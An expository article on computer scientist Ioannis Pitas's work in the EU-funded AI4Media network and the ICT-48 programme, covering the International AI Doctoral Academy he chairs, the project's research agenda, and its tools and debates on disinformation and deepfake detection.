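# Ioannis Pitas in AI4Media and the EU's ICT-48 networks of AI research centres

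## The ICT-48 networks and Pitas's place in them

Ioannis Pitas is a computer scientist at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki (AUTH) in Greece who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. From 2020 to 2024 he led his university's share of AI4Media, an EU-funded consortium that researched AI for the media. He also chairs the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which AI4Media set up with its sister projects. AI4Media was one of four "networks of excellence", the EU's term for consortia of research centres that share a research agenda, exchanges and training. The EU funded all four through a single call, ICT-48, under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020.

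### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission opened the call in July 2019 with a budget of EUR 50 million, according to *EU invests €50 million to create network of Artificial Intelligence excellence centres* (2019), a notice from the Centro de Documentación Europea de la Universidad de Almería in Spain. The Commission acknowledged in the call text, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects), that Europe had many leading research centres, but added that "efforts are scattered". In the Commission's view, labs worked in isolation, duplicated each other's work and never reached the size they needed to compete internationally.

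The Commission gave no figures for how much work the labs duplicated or what the duplication cost, so this was a premise of the call and not a finding. The winning applicants adopted this premise, as applicants to such a call could be expected to do. In the project description on CORDIS, *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*, the AI4Media partners promised to bring together "the currently fragmented European AI landscape" in their field.

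The remedy was to pay for links between good labs, without building a new institute. The Commission would select up to four networks and thought a contribution of up to EUR 12 million appropriate for each. One further project, with up to EUR 2 million, would coordinate them. (Four times 12 plus 2 makes the 50 million.) These were guide figures, and applicants could ask for other sums. In return, each network took on quite a long list of duties:

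- a common research agenda on a major scientific or technological problem with industrial relevance, with targets and a method for checking progress;
- use cases, meaning practical applications in which the researchers would demonstrate that progress;
- PhD and postdoctoral programmes run jointly with industry, which the Commission hoped would become a "world-recognised brand" and keep researchers in Europe after their doctorates;
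- collaborative projects, staff exchanges or other ties between the member labs, with the option of passing up to a fifth of the EU money to outsiders;
- contributions to the AI-on-Demand platform, an EU-backed site for sharing AI tools, data and expertise.

The Commission also expected the networks to help develop "ethical and trustworthy" AI as a European trademark. The EU uses "trustworthy" to mean lawful, ethical and robust. For researchers, that meant working on ways to explain what a system does, remove its biases and verify that it behaves safely.

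### The five projects

By March 2020 the Commission had made its choice. Two associations of European AI researchers stood behind the winners, and both date from 2018: CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, and ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five successful proposals, as the association announced in DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"* (2020). The fifth, ELISE, built on ELLIS. So a scheme against fragmentation had to start by joining up two umbrella organisations that had grown up side by side. The projects were these:

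- AI4Media, under Yiannis Kompatsiaris of the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Thessaloniki, worked on AI for media, society and democracy.
- ELISE, under Samuel Kaski of Aalto University in Finland, did fundamental research driven by machine learning.
- HumanE AI Net, under Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), pursued AI systems that enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it.
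- TAILOR, under Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden, looked for the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI by combining learning, reasoning and optimisation.
- VISION, under Holger Hoos of Leiden University in the Netherlands, was the coordinating project, which linked the four networks to each other and to the Commission.

The division by theme was not very strict. Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence* shows that ELISE's researchers also promised explainable and trustworthy results. HumanE AI Net included members of both ELLIS and CLAIRE, and TAILOR also aimed to reduce fragmentation, according to AI4Europe's *Europe's Network of AI Excellence Centres*. AI4Media differed from the other three networks in serving one industry. They focused on a scientific question or a general aim for AI, while AI4Media's partners began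 from what broadcasters, newsrooms, archives and game studios might need.

CLAIRE described the EUR 50 million as seed money for "much larger investments in the near future". According to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*, the EU has since put over EUR 100 million into nine such networks, with more than 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. That is more than EUR 11 million per network, close to the 2019 guide figure. On those figures, the Commission funded more networks of about the same size, which is less than CLAIRE had hoped for.

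### AI4Media's structure and money

AI4Media ran for 48 months, from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. The partners first met online, during the pandemic. AI4Media's *First meeting of many* (2020) reports that 30 organisations from 16 countries attended: 9 universities, 9 research centres and 12 industrial partners. AI4Media also had 35 associate members. The network included law researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, IBM's research arm, the broadcasters Deutsche Welle, RAI and VRT, and the Paris music research institute IRCAM.

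The call's guide figure of EUR 12 million in EU money sets a rough upper limit on the budget. Even with the full amount, AI4Media's 30 partners would have averaged EUR 100,000 each per year over four years, perhaps enough for a researcher or two. About EUR 1 million also went to 20 outside projects through open competitions, according to the consortium's own final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. This budget could pay for joint papers, shared software, meetings and exchanges, but not for a large laboratory, which the call did not require.

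The partners set themselves six objectives, which follow the call fairly closely:

- write a European research agenda for AI in the media, and monitor the technology's effects and the law on it through an observatory;
- do research in four areas, namely new methods of machine learning, trustworthy AI, the analysis and creation of multimedia content, and AI centred on people and society;
- contribute to a European "ethical brand" of AI for the media;
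- establish a doctoral academy;
- supply tools to the AI-on-Demand platform;
- try the research out in seven use cases, from disinformation to games.

### Who did what

AI4Media's (2023) agenda for a two-day plenary meeting in Florence is the clearest record of how the partners divided the work. It has a slot for each of the project's work packages, with one or more organisations listed beside it.

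| Work package | Subject | Partner in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Management | CERTH |
| 2 | European vision, policy and research agendas | KU Leuven, University of Amsterdam |
| 3 | New learning paradigms and distributed AI | University of Trento |
| 4 | Explainability, robustness and privacy | IBM |
| 5 | Content-centred AI | University of Florence |
| 6 | Human- and society-centred AI | CEA (France), KU Leuven |
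| 7 | Integration with the AI-on-Demand platform | Fraunhofer IAIS (Germany) |
| 8 | Use cases and demonstrators | VRT, ATC |
| 9 | Doctoral academy and exchange programme | AUTH |
| 10 | Community outreach and growth | F6S |
| 11 | Communication, dissemination and exploitation | LOBA, ATC |

CERTH coordinated the project, with Kompatsiaris, who directs its Information Technologies Institute, as coordinator and his colleague Filareti Tsalakanidou as project manager. Pitas was AUTH's "principal investigator", according to the project's biography of him, AI4Media's *Ioannis Pitas*, so he was responsible for the work of one of the 30 partners.

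That work centred on work package 9, which AUTH probably led, though the evidence is indirect. The agenda gives the package's slot to AUTH alone, but this doesn't prove formal leadership. KU Leuven and Amsterdam had the slot for work package 2, yet CERTH was the responsible partner for that package's best-known product, the Strategic Research Agenda. *IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (Pitas, Koroni and colleagues, 2021), the first formal report from work package 9, is better evidence. AUTH was the responsible partner for the report, and Pitas was its editor and the first of its seven authors. Together, the agenda and the report support the conclusion that AUTH ran the package and that Pitas ran AUTH's part of it, although AUTH's formal title of work package leader remains an inference.

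The 2021 report is also the founding document of the doctoral academy. It sets out the academy's governance, its first curriculum and the terms of a memorandum of understanding for universities to sign. Pitas sent the first draft to his co-authors, who came from AUTH, CERTH, the University of Florence and the Swiss institute Idiap, in January 2021, less than five months into the project. The consortium delivered the finished text on 27 February, a day before the deadline. Although the idea began inside AI4Media, Pitas and colleagues credited VISION as co-initiator because it was the first of the other projects to adopt the plan. Through the academy, Pitas's influence reached beyond AI4Media to all of ICT-48, though he sat on its first management board without a vote.

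Pitas had a much smaller part in the *AI4Media Strategic Research Agenda*, the project's published statement of research priorities for AI in the media. Tsalakanidou (2023) wrote and edited it, and Pitas is one of 44 listed contributors, two of them from AUTH. The list doesn't show who wrote which passage, so one can't read the agenda as a statement of Pitas's own views or credit him with its priorities. CERTH and the partners produced the agenda after the project's reviewers recommended it. They released it as a booklet in March 2023 and added it to the grant agreement as a formal deliverable only in November of that year. Its contents then went into a joint research agenda for all the ICT-48 networks.

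Pitas directed neither AI4Media nor ICT-48. AI4Media's *Testimonial* page, which has video interviews from the project's last summer, lists him as "AIDA chair" and Kompatsiaris as "AI4Media coordinator". Readers could confuse the roles because CERTH and AUTH are both in Thessaloniki, Pitas has since taken a post at the institute that coordinated AI4Media, and his biography lists AI4Media next to a European project that he did coordinate. ICT-48 had no overall director. The closest equivalent was VISION, led by Hoos, which had a mandate to coordinate networks that each had their own leader.

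### Pitas's career

Pitas took his diploma and doctorate in electrical engineering at AUTH and was a professor of computer science there from 1994 to 2025. He directed its Artificial Intelligence and Information Analysis (AIIA) laboratory, through which AUTH took part in AI4Media. The laboratory works on machine learning, computer vision and autonomous systems such as drones. It is not a large group. In November 2024 it had five faculty members, one postdoctoral researcher and a little over 20 other researchers, and had worked on 75 European and national projects, according to AIIA Lab's *AIIA.CVML at a glance* (2024). Pitas has been principal investigator in 47 projects. He led MULTIDRONE, a Horizon 2020 project on filming with teams of drones, and coordinates TEMA, a project on mapping and prediction for emergency management under the successor programme, Horizon Europe. He is a fellow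 of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and founded an initiative on autonomous systems within it. His most recent biography, Aristotle Forum's *Ioannis Pitas*, credits him with over 980 papers, more than 39,400 citations and first place in Greece in Research.com's 2022 ranking of computer scientists. Scientists choose such figures for their own biographies, but these leave little doubt that he was an established researcher with long experience of EU projects when he joined AI4Media. In 2026 he is a senior researcher at both AUTH and CERTH's Information Technologies Institute, and he still chairs AIDA and coordinates TEMA.

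Pitas has used this standing to argue for three positions in public. He thinks Europe's universities should share doctoral education, and the report he edited in 2021 already listed among AIDA's aims a charter under which they would recognise each other's PhD credits. He holds that disinformation, meaning false content spread to deceive, is a social problem as well as a technical one. He also believes that European research policy needs clear goals more than money. That last view is in some tension with the case CLAIRE made for the networks in 2020, when it warned that the United States, China and Canada were investing "substantially higher amounts" in AI and that Europe had to spend much more to keep up.

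## A shared doctoral academy for Europe

Shared doctoral education is the one idea Pitas argues for in public that he has been able to try out, through AIDA. The founders start their case for the academy with the limits of a single university. A doctoral student in AI can normally take only the courses that local staff can teach, and a department with several computer vision specialists may have nobody to teach reinforcement learning or AI law. If universities open their courses to each other's students, each student can choose from all of them.

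The founders also hoped to keep talent in Europe. In CORDIS's *Project description*, the AI4Media partners promised a PhD programme that would provide "motivation to prevent brain drain". In *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)*, Pitas (2021) added that the academy could attract doctoral students and help secure Europe's "strategic autonomy" in AI. This part of the case is much more speculative. A better choice of courses may make a European doctorate more attractive, but graduates decide where to work later, when salaries and computing power may matter more.

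### From one project to five

The ICT-48 call required PhD programmes from every network, so AI4Media's sister projects had similar work to do. In AI4Media's first six months, its partners held seven online meetings about the academy among themselves and four with the other projects. They compared work plans and wrote down the minimum that most prospective members could agree on, which became the memorandum of understanding. By February 2021, VISION, HumanE AI Net and ELISE had joined. TAILOR already had people on the committees and was completing the formalities.

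AIDA officially opened on 3 November 2021. Pitas counted 67 members that month, 50 of them universities and the rest research institutes and companies. The total reached 73 by February 2022, according to AI4Media's *A successful launch of the International Doctoral Academy on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and 80 by the end of the project.

### What the members signed

In the memorandum, as Pitas and colleagues reported it, there are four kinds of member:

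- founding members, the universities from ICT-48 projects that signed first;
- full members, meaning universities with doctoral studies in AI in the EU or in countries associated with its research programmes (founding members belong to this group too);
- associate members, meaning such universities elsewhere in the world;
- research and industry members, meaning research institutions and companies that work on AI.

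Each full member has one representative in the General Assembly, AIDA's highest body. Companies and universities from further afield can take part in the teaching but have no seat in the assembly. The assembly elects a five-member management board and a coordinator, which is the university that hosts AIDA's office. Both serve four-year terms. The coordinator's representative chairs the board and the assembly. The memorandum gave AUTH the first term as coordinator, which would explain how Pitas became chair.

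Pitas had no vote on the academy's first board. Its four voting members came from ELISE, HumanE AI Net, TAILOR and VISION, so AI4Media had no vote even though it had started the academy. The founders gave no reason for this. Perhaps it reassured the other projects that AUTH would not run the academy alone.

Membership carries no financial obligations in principle. The host pays for organising a course, and the home university or the student pays for attending. Until the end of 2024, AIDA's own resources were to come mainly from the ICT-48 projects. Universities must open some courses to AIDA students, but on terms they set. Any member can refuse a decision that conflicts with national law or its internal rules, and can leave with six months' notice. These terms made AIDA very easy to join but left it with little power to make a university change anything.

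The memorandum is valid from 2021 to 2026. The General Assembly can extend it, but there seems to be no public notice that it has done so. AUTH's first term as coordinator should have ended around 2025, yet Pitas is still chair. His professorship has ended, but the rules allow retired professors to represent a university. The members may have renewed AUTH's term without announcing it, or they may have continued without renewing it.

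### One course, step by step

Suppose that a doctoral student at the University of Malta wanted to learn about memory networks, which are neural networks with a separate store of information, in the spring of 2021. The University of Florence offered a short course on them through AIDA. A short course meant 16 hours of teaching and 1.5 credits under ECTS, the European system for transferring credits between universities. (A semester course of 40 to 70 hours carried 5 to 7 credits.) Under AIDA's rules, this is what would happen:

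1. The student registers with AIDA through AUTH. Registration is for doctoral students and postdocs at member institutions.
2. The student asks for a place on the course, the student's supervisor confirms the request, and the lecturer in Florence handles the paperwork there.
3. After the course, the lecturer informs AUTH whether the student completed it.
4. Malta decides whether the credits count towards the student's doctorate. It is free to refuse, and Florence is free not to grant any credits in the first place.
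5. Once the student has collected enough credits, AIDA issues a Certificate of Course Attendance. The certificate is not a degree, which only Malta can award.

AIDA later added a second enrolment on its own website, alongside the one with the lecturer. In its application form for course organisers, AIDA tells students to complete both so that the course appears on their certificate.

If Malta refuses the credits, the student has learned something useful but still has to take as many courses at home as before.

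### Targets and results

AI4Media had numerical targets for its doctoral work, and Pitas and colleagues measured early progress against them in February 2021. One target, establishing a PhD programme, is harder to check than the others. They marked it 100% complete based on their own report, when students still enrolled by emailing lecturers.

| Measure | Target | February 2021 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
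| PhD students | More than 25 with AI4Media funding, more than 30 with other funding | 6 and 8 interested | 243 students |
| Secondments (working visits) | More than 100, over 35% of them between research and industry | 3 planned | 88 funded exchanges |
| New or improved courses | More than 30 | 6 | 82 courses |
| Summer schools | 4 | 3 planned | 14 |

The figures for students, exchanges and courses come from the consortium's final report on CORDIS, which also reports 160 AIDA lecturers. The number of summer schools is Pitas's own count. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), an article for the Greek Mathematical Society, Pitas (2025) writes that AIDA offered 99 courses, 14 summer schools and 70 lectures over four years, with 10,000 registrations.

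AIDA's figures are well above most of its targets, but the two probably cover different things. The targets were for AI4Media alone, while the totals for students and courses cover all five projects. AIDA also counts postdocs as students. The course target was for new or improved courses by AI4Media partners, whereas the 82 may include existing courses that members opened to outsiders. If AI4Media, as one of four networks, accounted for a quarter of each total, it had about 61 students, just above the combined target of 55, and about 20 courses, below the target. Its share may well have been larger, since AUTH ran the academy and Pitas taught three of the ten courses in the first spring programme.

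The Junior Fellows exchanges allow a fairer comparison because the programme belonged to AI4Media. It was for master's students, doctoral students and early postdocs, and either the home or the host institution had to be an AI4Media partner. In-person visits lasted one to three months, and visitors wrote a two-page report at the end. The home institution kept paying the visitor's salary, while CERTH contributed to the other costs from a reserve fund. The pandemic delayed the first visits, so the organisers also allowed virtual exchanges.

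AI4Media (2024) counted 88 exchanges involving 65 organisations. The number of exchanges was more than a tenth below the target, though the true gap may be smaller. The consortium was counting funded exchanges, so it may have left out some virtual ones, which needed no funding. It did not report what share of the exchanges involved industry.

All of these figures come from AI4Media or Pitas, and some suggest that AIDA was less of a doctoral school than its name implies. It had 243 students and 80 members, or about three students per member. AI4Media also reported that more than 2,000 students, researchers and professionals had attended its courses. Unless each registered student took about eight courses, most of the people attending, often online, were not AIDA students. Teaching them was a real service to the public. But the published totals omit the figures needed to test the founders'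 case: how many credits home universities recognised, how many certificates AIDA issued, and where its students went to work.

### Is AI a discipline of its own?

A common doctoral curriculum makes more sense if AI is a subject in its own right, and Pitas thinks it is becoming one. He calls it "AI Science and Engineering" and, in lecture slides of the same title, defines it as the interdisciplinary study and engineering of artificial systems that imitate or surpass human intelligence in analysing information and interacting with the world.

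His main argument is historical. In the 19th century, physics and chemistry gave rise to fields such as electrical and mechanical engineering. Computer science grew out of mathematics in the mid-20th century, and Pitas writes in his Greek article that mathematicians lost the new field without quite noticing. He believes that computer science is now producing AI, data science and network science in the same way, because information has become an object of science on a par with matter and life.

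He also argues on practical grounds that a single degree in computer science or electrical engineering no longer has room for everything an AI specialist should know. Universities have already begun to respond. In *Undergraduate University AI Education*, Pitas, Sotireli and colleagues counted 64 universities outside China with undergraduate AI studies, nearly half of them in Europe, and 440 programmes that the Chinese education ministry had approved by 2022. They also drew up an undergraduate curriculum based on AIDA's doctoral one. Pitas would like new "Schools of Information Science and Engineering" to house AI departments alongside departments of mathematics, computer science and computer engineering.

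The opposing view is that AI should stay within computer science and mathematics, where it has traditionally been. Pitas himself supplies much of the evidence for this. In his slides he asks whether AI has its own scientific methodology, but he doesn't name one and replies that a new discipline may not need it. The training he recommends is largely mathematics: calculus, optimisation, linear algebra and probability. He concedes that interdisciplinary studies risk being shallow and that the market drives many of the new programmes. The historical argument is also selective, since databases and operating systems grew into large specialisms without leaving computer science.

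The survey's evidence is also mixed. Pitas and his co-authors rate AI education in the United States and Canada among the best in the world, yet universities there mostly offer AI as a specialisation for master's and doctoral students. In his slides, Pitas lists 59 undergraduate programmes but only 12 AI schools and departments, so most universities with an AI degree seem to have no separate AI department. This is decent evidence of demand for AI degrees but rather weak evidence that AI is a new science. Pitas was still lecturing under the title "Is Artificial Intelligence an Independent Science?" in May 2026, though his answer was clearly yes, according to *AI at AUTh*, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's programme for a public event.

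### Shared courses or shared supervision

The more important dispute for AIDA is whether voluntary course sharing integrates doctoral training. The argument for the voluntary approach is that national law and each university's own rules govern doctorates, so an academy that insisted on recognition of its credits would probably have had few members. AIDA's sister network TAILOR was just as cautious. In *Mapping of AI-oriented PhD programmes at TAILOR partners*, Sokol and Flach found relevant doctoral training at all 44 partners they examined, and saw their survey as a step towards a joint curriculum that members could adapt freely. The argument against the voluntary approach is that every doctorate can stay exactly as it was if no university has to recognise a shared course.

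ELLIS, the association behind ELISE, runs a more demanding doctoral programme in which institutions share applicants and supervisors. One central application reaches 50 to 100 institutions, according to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program*. Students on the academic track have supervisors in two European countries and spend at least six months with the second, according to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details*. On the industry and interdisciplinary tracks, both partners may be in the same city. To receive the ELLIS certificate, participants must complete the exchange and publish in leading venues, under the rules in ELLIS's *About the program*. ELLIS received 2,111 complete applications for the 2025/2026 intake, 43% more than a year earlier, from people of 104 nationalities.

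These are applicants, so their number can't be compared with AIDA's 243 students. ELLIS is not fully integrated either, since its certificate requires no common courses and some students bypass central recruitment, entering by nomination after they have begun a doctorate. Italy's national doctorate in AI is a better model for compulsory coursework. Its students normally take at least 140 hours of teaching and pass exams in three or more courses, according to Sapienza University of Rome's *Annual report*. However, the Italian universities have the advantage of working within one country's law.

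Still, ELLIS changes who supervises a student and where the student works, which AIDA does not. If integration means that institutions in different countries share the work of a doctorate, ELLIS has gone further, but for a selected group, while AIDA has offered less to a wider public. The two approaches are compatible, and ICT-48 money supported both. ELLIS Amsterdam's *ELLIS PhD & Postdoc Program* names an ELISE mobility grant as a usual source of funds for the six-month exchanges. The closest equivalent on AIDA's side was the Junior Fellows visits, which were shorter, did not require a second supervisor and depended on AI4Media's budget. The consortium stated in its final report that it had ensured AIDA's sustainability, but did not say the same about these visits.

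### AIDA without AI4Media's funding

AIDA has continued, at least as an organiser of events, since AI4Media's funding ended. In October 2024 it still offered short courses, seasonal schools and semester courses for AIDA students only, according to *AIDA a European initiative aimed at promoting PhD level AI education* (2024), a notice from AI4AGRI, a Romanian project on AI in farming.

From 14 to 18 July 2025, AIDA and AUTH held a summer school on current trends in AI in Thessaloniki, with remote participation by video. Pitas gave an introductory course on deep learning the day before it opened. The organisers wanted to retrain staff in industry and universities quickly, according to Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Invited Lectures, Tutorials, Short Courses, Workshops*. EETN's invitation, *ΕΕΤΝ supports the AIDA Symposium & Summer School*, says the event was for "any AI enthusiast",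 including the general public. AIDA's founders had designed it for a much narrower audience of doctoral students and postdocs.

The next summer school moved to the University of Debrecen in Hungary, which scheduled it for 24 to 28 August 2026. Pitas is the opening speaker, and the others include Mohamed Chetouani, a member of AIDA's first management board. The university's *AIDA AICET 2026* lists research lectures, workshops by the chip company NVIDIA, a hackathon and a session on digital marketing. AIDA students paid EUR 180 instead of the full EUR 240. It is a good sign for AIDA that a second university was willing to host, because under the memorandum AIDA relies on hosts to organise and pay for activities.

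Credits still worked as they had in 2021. AUTH offered a certificate to participants who attended more than 70% of the event, while Debrecen offered credits, under its own conditions, to doctoral students at its school of informatics. Students from elsewhere would have had to ask their home universities for credits. The charter for mutual recognition that AIDA's founders hoped for does not seem to exist yet.

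## AI for the media and the problem of disinformation

AI4Media's partners treated disinformation mainly as a problem of verification, in which a fact-checker must find out quickly whether a suspicious video is genuine. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Social Impact of AI Science and Engineering*, Pitas starts at an earlier stage, when editors, search engines and social media companies select what people see. The two views are compatible but lead to different priorities. Better detectors help if fact-checkers lack the means to expose fakes, but much less if falsehoods spread because of how platforms rank posts and what schools teach.

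### The research agenda

AI4Media's partners drew up their Strategic Research Agenda after a public survey, interviews and workshops with researchers and media professionals. Tsalakanidou sets out what each of the project's four research areas covers:

- New learning paradigms, meaning systems that learn from few examples, keep learning while in use or run across many devices.
- Content-centred AI, which describes, summarises, restores or generates text, sound and video.
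- Human- and society-centred AI, which includes tools against manipulation and disinformation, the analysis of online political debate and a better understanding of local news across languages.
- Trustworthy AI, which covers robustness against attacks, explanations of a system's decisions, fairness and privacy.

The partners wanted the work on trustworthy AI to guide the other three areas. One of the agenda's examples is bias in language models. Developers train these models on internet text, most of which is in widely spoken languages and written by men and people from large countries, so a newsroom that uses such a model may publish wording that ignores or offends smaller groups.

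Disinformation was the subject of one of this programme's seven use cases, according to Futurium's *The AI4Media Strategic Research Agenda on AI for the Media Industry*. The others were a news assistant for journalists, video production, games, music-making, social science research, and organising and moderating content.

By the end of the project, the consortium had produced more than 430 publications, 45 open datasets and 110 pieces of open software, according to CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*. It had also built 11 demonstrators for the use cases. The consortium counted these outputs itself, and the totals don't measure how many newsrooms use any of the software.

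### Law, ethics and the Observatory

AI4Media's ethics work included technical research on trustworthy AI. Legal scholars and social scientists also monitored EU law on AI, studied AI's effects on the economy and democracy, and drafted policy recommendations.

Their report on content moderation is a good example. Platforms use matching systems, which compare new uploads with known material, and classifiers, which predict whether a post breaks a rule. Either can cause a user to lose a post or an account. Automated moderation has trouble with context and lacks representative training data, and concepts such as hate speech are hard to turn into code, according to AI4Media's *First-ever European Media Industry Outlook published by the European Commission* (2023). For instance, a propaganda clip and a news report debunking it may contain the same footage.

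The AI Media Observatory was meant to make this work accessible to people outside the project. The partners planned to launch it in early 2023 and later postponed the final version to October. They designed it as a website with policy analyses, a directory of experts and filmed interviews, and wanted it to outlive the project. It could inform lawmakers and editors but had no authority over platforms.

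### AUTH's technical work

AUTH's research under the grant was mostly about analysing and producing media. *Final report on Multimedia Summarisation, Analysis and Production* (Charalampakis and Pitas, 2024) collects results from ten organisations in 322 pages. Its subjects include video thumbnails, filming with drones and a piano synthesiser.

One chapter is on a method for summarising video, which Alexoudi, Mademlis and Pitas published as *Escaping Local Minima in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Summarization* (2023). The aim is to pick a few key frames that represent a whole video, without training on examples that people have labelled. It works roughly like this:

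1. A neural network, the selector, gives every frame a score for importance.
2. A second network tries to reconstruct the video from the high-scoring frames.
3. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell the reconstruction from the original. If it can't, the selector has chosen well.
4. A further component adjusts the scores by trial and error, with the discriminator's output as its reward.

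Training of this kind often stops at a local minimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best available. The researchers therefore trained the system a second time and rewarded it for moving away from the first solution. On two public datasets, the retrained system did better than the original method and earlier ones.

That is a solid but narrow technical advance. Key frames matter for verification because a fact-checker can search the web for earlier copies of them. But AUTH built none of the services that AI4Media tested against disinformation, so Pitas's lectures on disinformation were largely separate from his laboratory's work in the project.

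### Deutsche Welle's use case

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) and the Athens Technology Center (ATC) ran the disinformation use case. They began by asking 19 European fact-checkers and other specialists what they needed. Sixteen (84%) had a high or moderate need for help in detecting wholly synthetic media, and 17 (89%) for help in finding synthetic elements in otherwise ordinary material, according to DW Innovation and ATC iLab's *AI Support Needed to Counteract Disinformation* (2022). The sample was small, and the organisers had selected the respondents for their specialist work.

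One respondent complained that 85% of the posts an AI system suggested for checking were useless. Another wrote, "We hardly find deepfakes, but we do see many 'cheap fakes'", which are crude manipulations that a person can recognise without AI. The survey took place in 2022, before good image generators were widely available, and the answers might well be different today. Still, a genuine video with a false caption can also deceive people, and a deepfake detector would not catch it.

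DW and ATC added new services to a laboratory version of Truly Media, their existing platform for collaborative verification. Plaum (2024), in *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work*, listed the first eight:

| Material | What the services do | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Estimate the probability that faces are deepfakes | CERTH |
| Video | Summarise long clips | CERTH |
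| Audio | Detect speech from the program Descript | Fraunhofer IDMT |
| Audio | Detect speech from a wider range of generators | CERTH |
| Audio | Find copied passages, match segments between files and notice a change of microphone (three services) | Fraunhofer IDMT |
| Text | Estimate whether the language model GPT-2 wrote a tweet | CEA |

A ninth service followed. Some of the tools aged quickly. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and ChatGPT had been public for more than a year when Plaum described the text service.

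The deepfake detector is the best documented of these services. Schlicht, Teyssou and colleagues (2022) introduced it as a web service when few researchers offered their detectors in that form. It extracts the faces from a video that a journalist submits, then calculates a deepfake probability for each face and for the whole clip. A result of 80% is not proof, so the journalist also has to check where the video came from and whether other evidence supports the result.

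DW asked for explanations as well as a score from the detector. DW Innovation's *AI in Media Tools* describes three documents that explain the detector to different readers. CERTH's developers wrote a technical "model card" covering its training data, performance and known weaknesses. DW and CERTH turned this into a plainer text for managers who decide whether a newsroom may use the tool. ATC then wrote a short guide for journalists on how to read a score and why the detector makes mistakes. Journalists can open the guide from the results window. IBM and CERTH also tested and strengthened the detector against changes to a video that are too small for people to see but can mislead an AI model.

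This is the most concrete way AI4Media applied the idea of trustworthy AI. None of the 2022 respondents had seen a verification tool with dedicated features of this kind. DW found the process slow because the developer, the platform's operator and the broadcaster had to cooperate on a single component.

There is much less evidence on whether the tools help journalists catch fakes. By September 2024, the demonstrator had been used only by test users, "not by actual investigators in a newsroom", according to Plaum, Bruccoleri and colleagues (2024) in *Empowering Media with Generative AI and Large Language Models*. The European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation* is more positive, saying that DW and the Belgian broadcaster VRT tested the tools in "real-world settings". Plaum worked on the use case, so his account deserves more weight. The two accounts may also describe the same tests,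 because DW's media professionals took part in the evaluation. DW Innovation's *Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA* reports that the laboratory version was still unreleased after the project ended, though the research continued in other projects and on the regular Truly Media platform.

### Pitas on information filtering

Pitas argued that the world produces far more data than the human brain can absorb, so people need help selecting and processing it. He saw AI as the current answer, but wrote that reasoning and the production of knowledge were "not there yet". That assessment is now out of date, since AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and have since proved results that had been open problems.

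Pitas calls anything that selects information for people an information filter, including news editors, search engines, recommendation systems and dating sites. He sees no difference in principle between recommending a product and recommending a politician. In both cases, the software profiles the items and the users, then matches them.

Pitas also argues that no filter is neutral. An editor depends on certain sources and may have commercial or political interests. A recommendation system can have poor training data or personalise too narrowly. People can reduce these biases, but no goal for a filter is universally correct, because societies disagree about what is objective. This argument is persuasive, but Pitas also calls filtering "a form of censorship", which stretches the word too far. Unlike a state censor, an editor who leaves out a story doesn't stop others from publishing it.

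The next part of the argument is that ranking by popularity or engagement rewards viral falsehoods, polarising posts and hate speech, because they attract attention. Search engines rank pages partly by popularity, and social media companies rank posts to keep users engaged and sell advertising. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that users were 70% more likely to share false ones than true ones. Their data run from 2006 to 2017, but Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking only in 2016. People readily spread falsehoods for years without it, which suggests that ranking makes an existing problem worse.

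Finally, Pitas blames close-knit online communities. Any two people on a social network are only five or six contacts apart, so a message can travel far. Members of a conspiratorial group find a welcoming audience there, feel stronger and hear the same claims repeatedly. He thinks a small militant minority can take over the conversation this way.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues gave the best-known reply to such arguments in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024). They concluded from earlier research that most people see little false and inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a fringe that actively looks for it. This is consistent with Pitas's account of a militant minority, but it is evidence against his view that whole societies are flooded with falsehood.

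Pitas also connects disinformation with mental health. He argues that constant online stimulation and fear of the unknown produce a "Generalized OnLine Affect and Cognition (GOLAC) disorder", in which people find everything new suspicious and become receptive to conspiracy theories. The term is his own, and it does not appear in either of the two main classifications of mental disorders, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR. The nearest entry in ICD-11 is gaming disorder, which is about losing control over gaming. Pitas mentions "partial studies" of GOLAC but names none, so the term is best read as a hypothesis about how people react to too much information.

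His remedies are fact-checking, better regulation, the break-up of monopolies and a major overhaul of education. He clearly cares most about education. He wants schools to teach critical and abstract thinking, clear expression and the classics, and to form knowledgeable citizens, for which he uses the Greek word *morphosis*. This is a little hard to reconcile with his remark that many people have neither the knowledge, the mental capacity nor the desire to understand a scientific explanation. Education can supply knowledge and perhaps desire, but it would not achieve much if mental capacity were the main obstacle.

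The only references in the slides are four books by Pitas, all self-published through Amazon in 2022. They share the title *Artificial Intelligence Science and Society* and cover the technology, the human mind, society and the environment. In a later lecture, *What is AI?*, Pitas lists the creation of fake news among the pitfalls of neural networks and again asks for a new kind of education.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

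AI4Media's coordinator, Kompatsiaris, told the European Commission that "there is no single solution" and called for a combination of tools, transparency, regulation and public awareness. His disagreement with Pitas is therefore about emphasis, and it depends on how much each remedy achieves.

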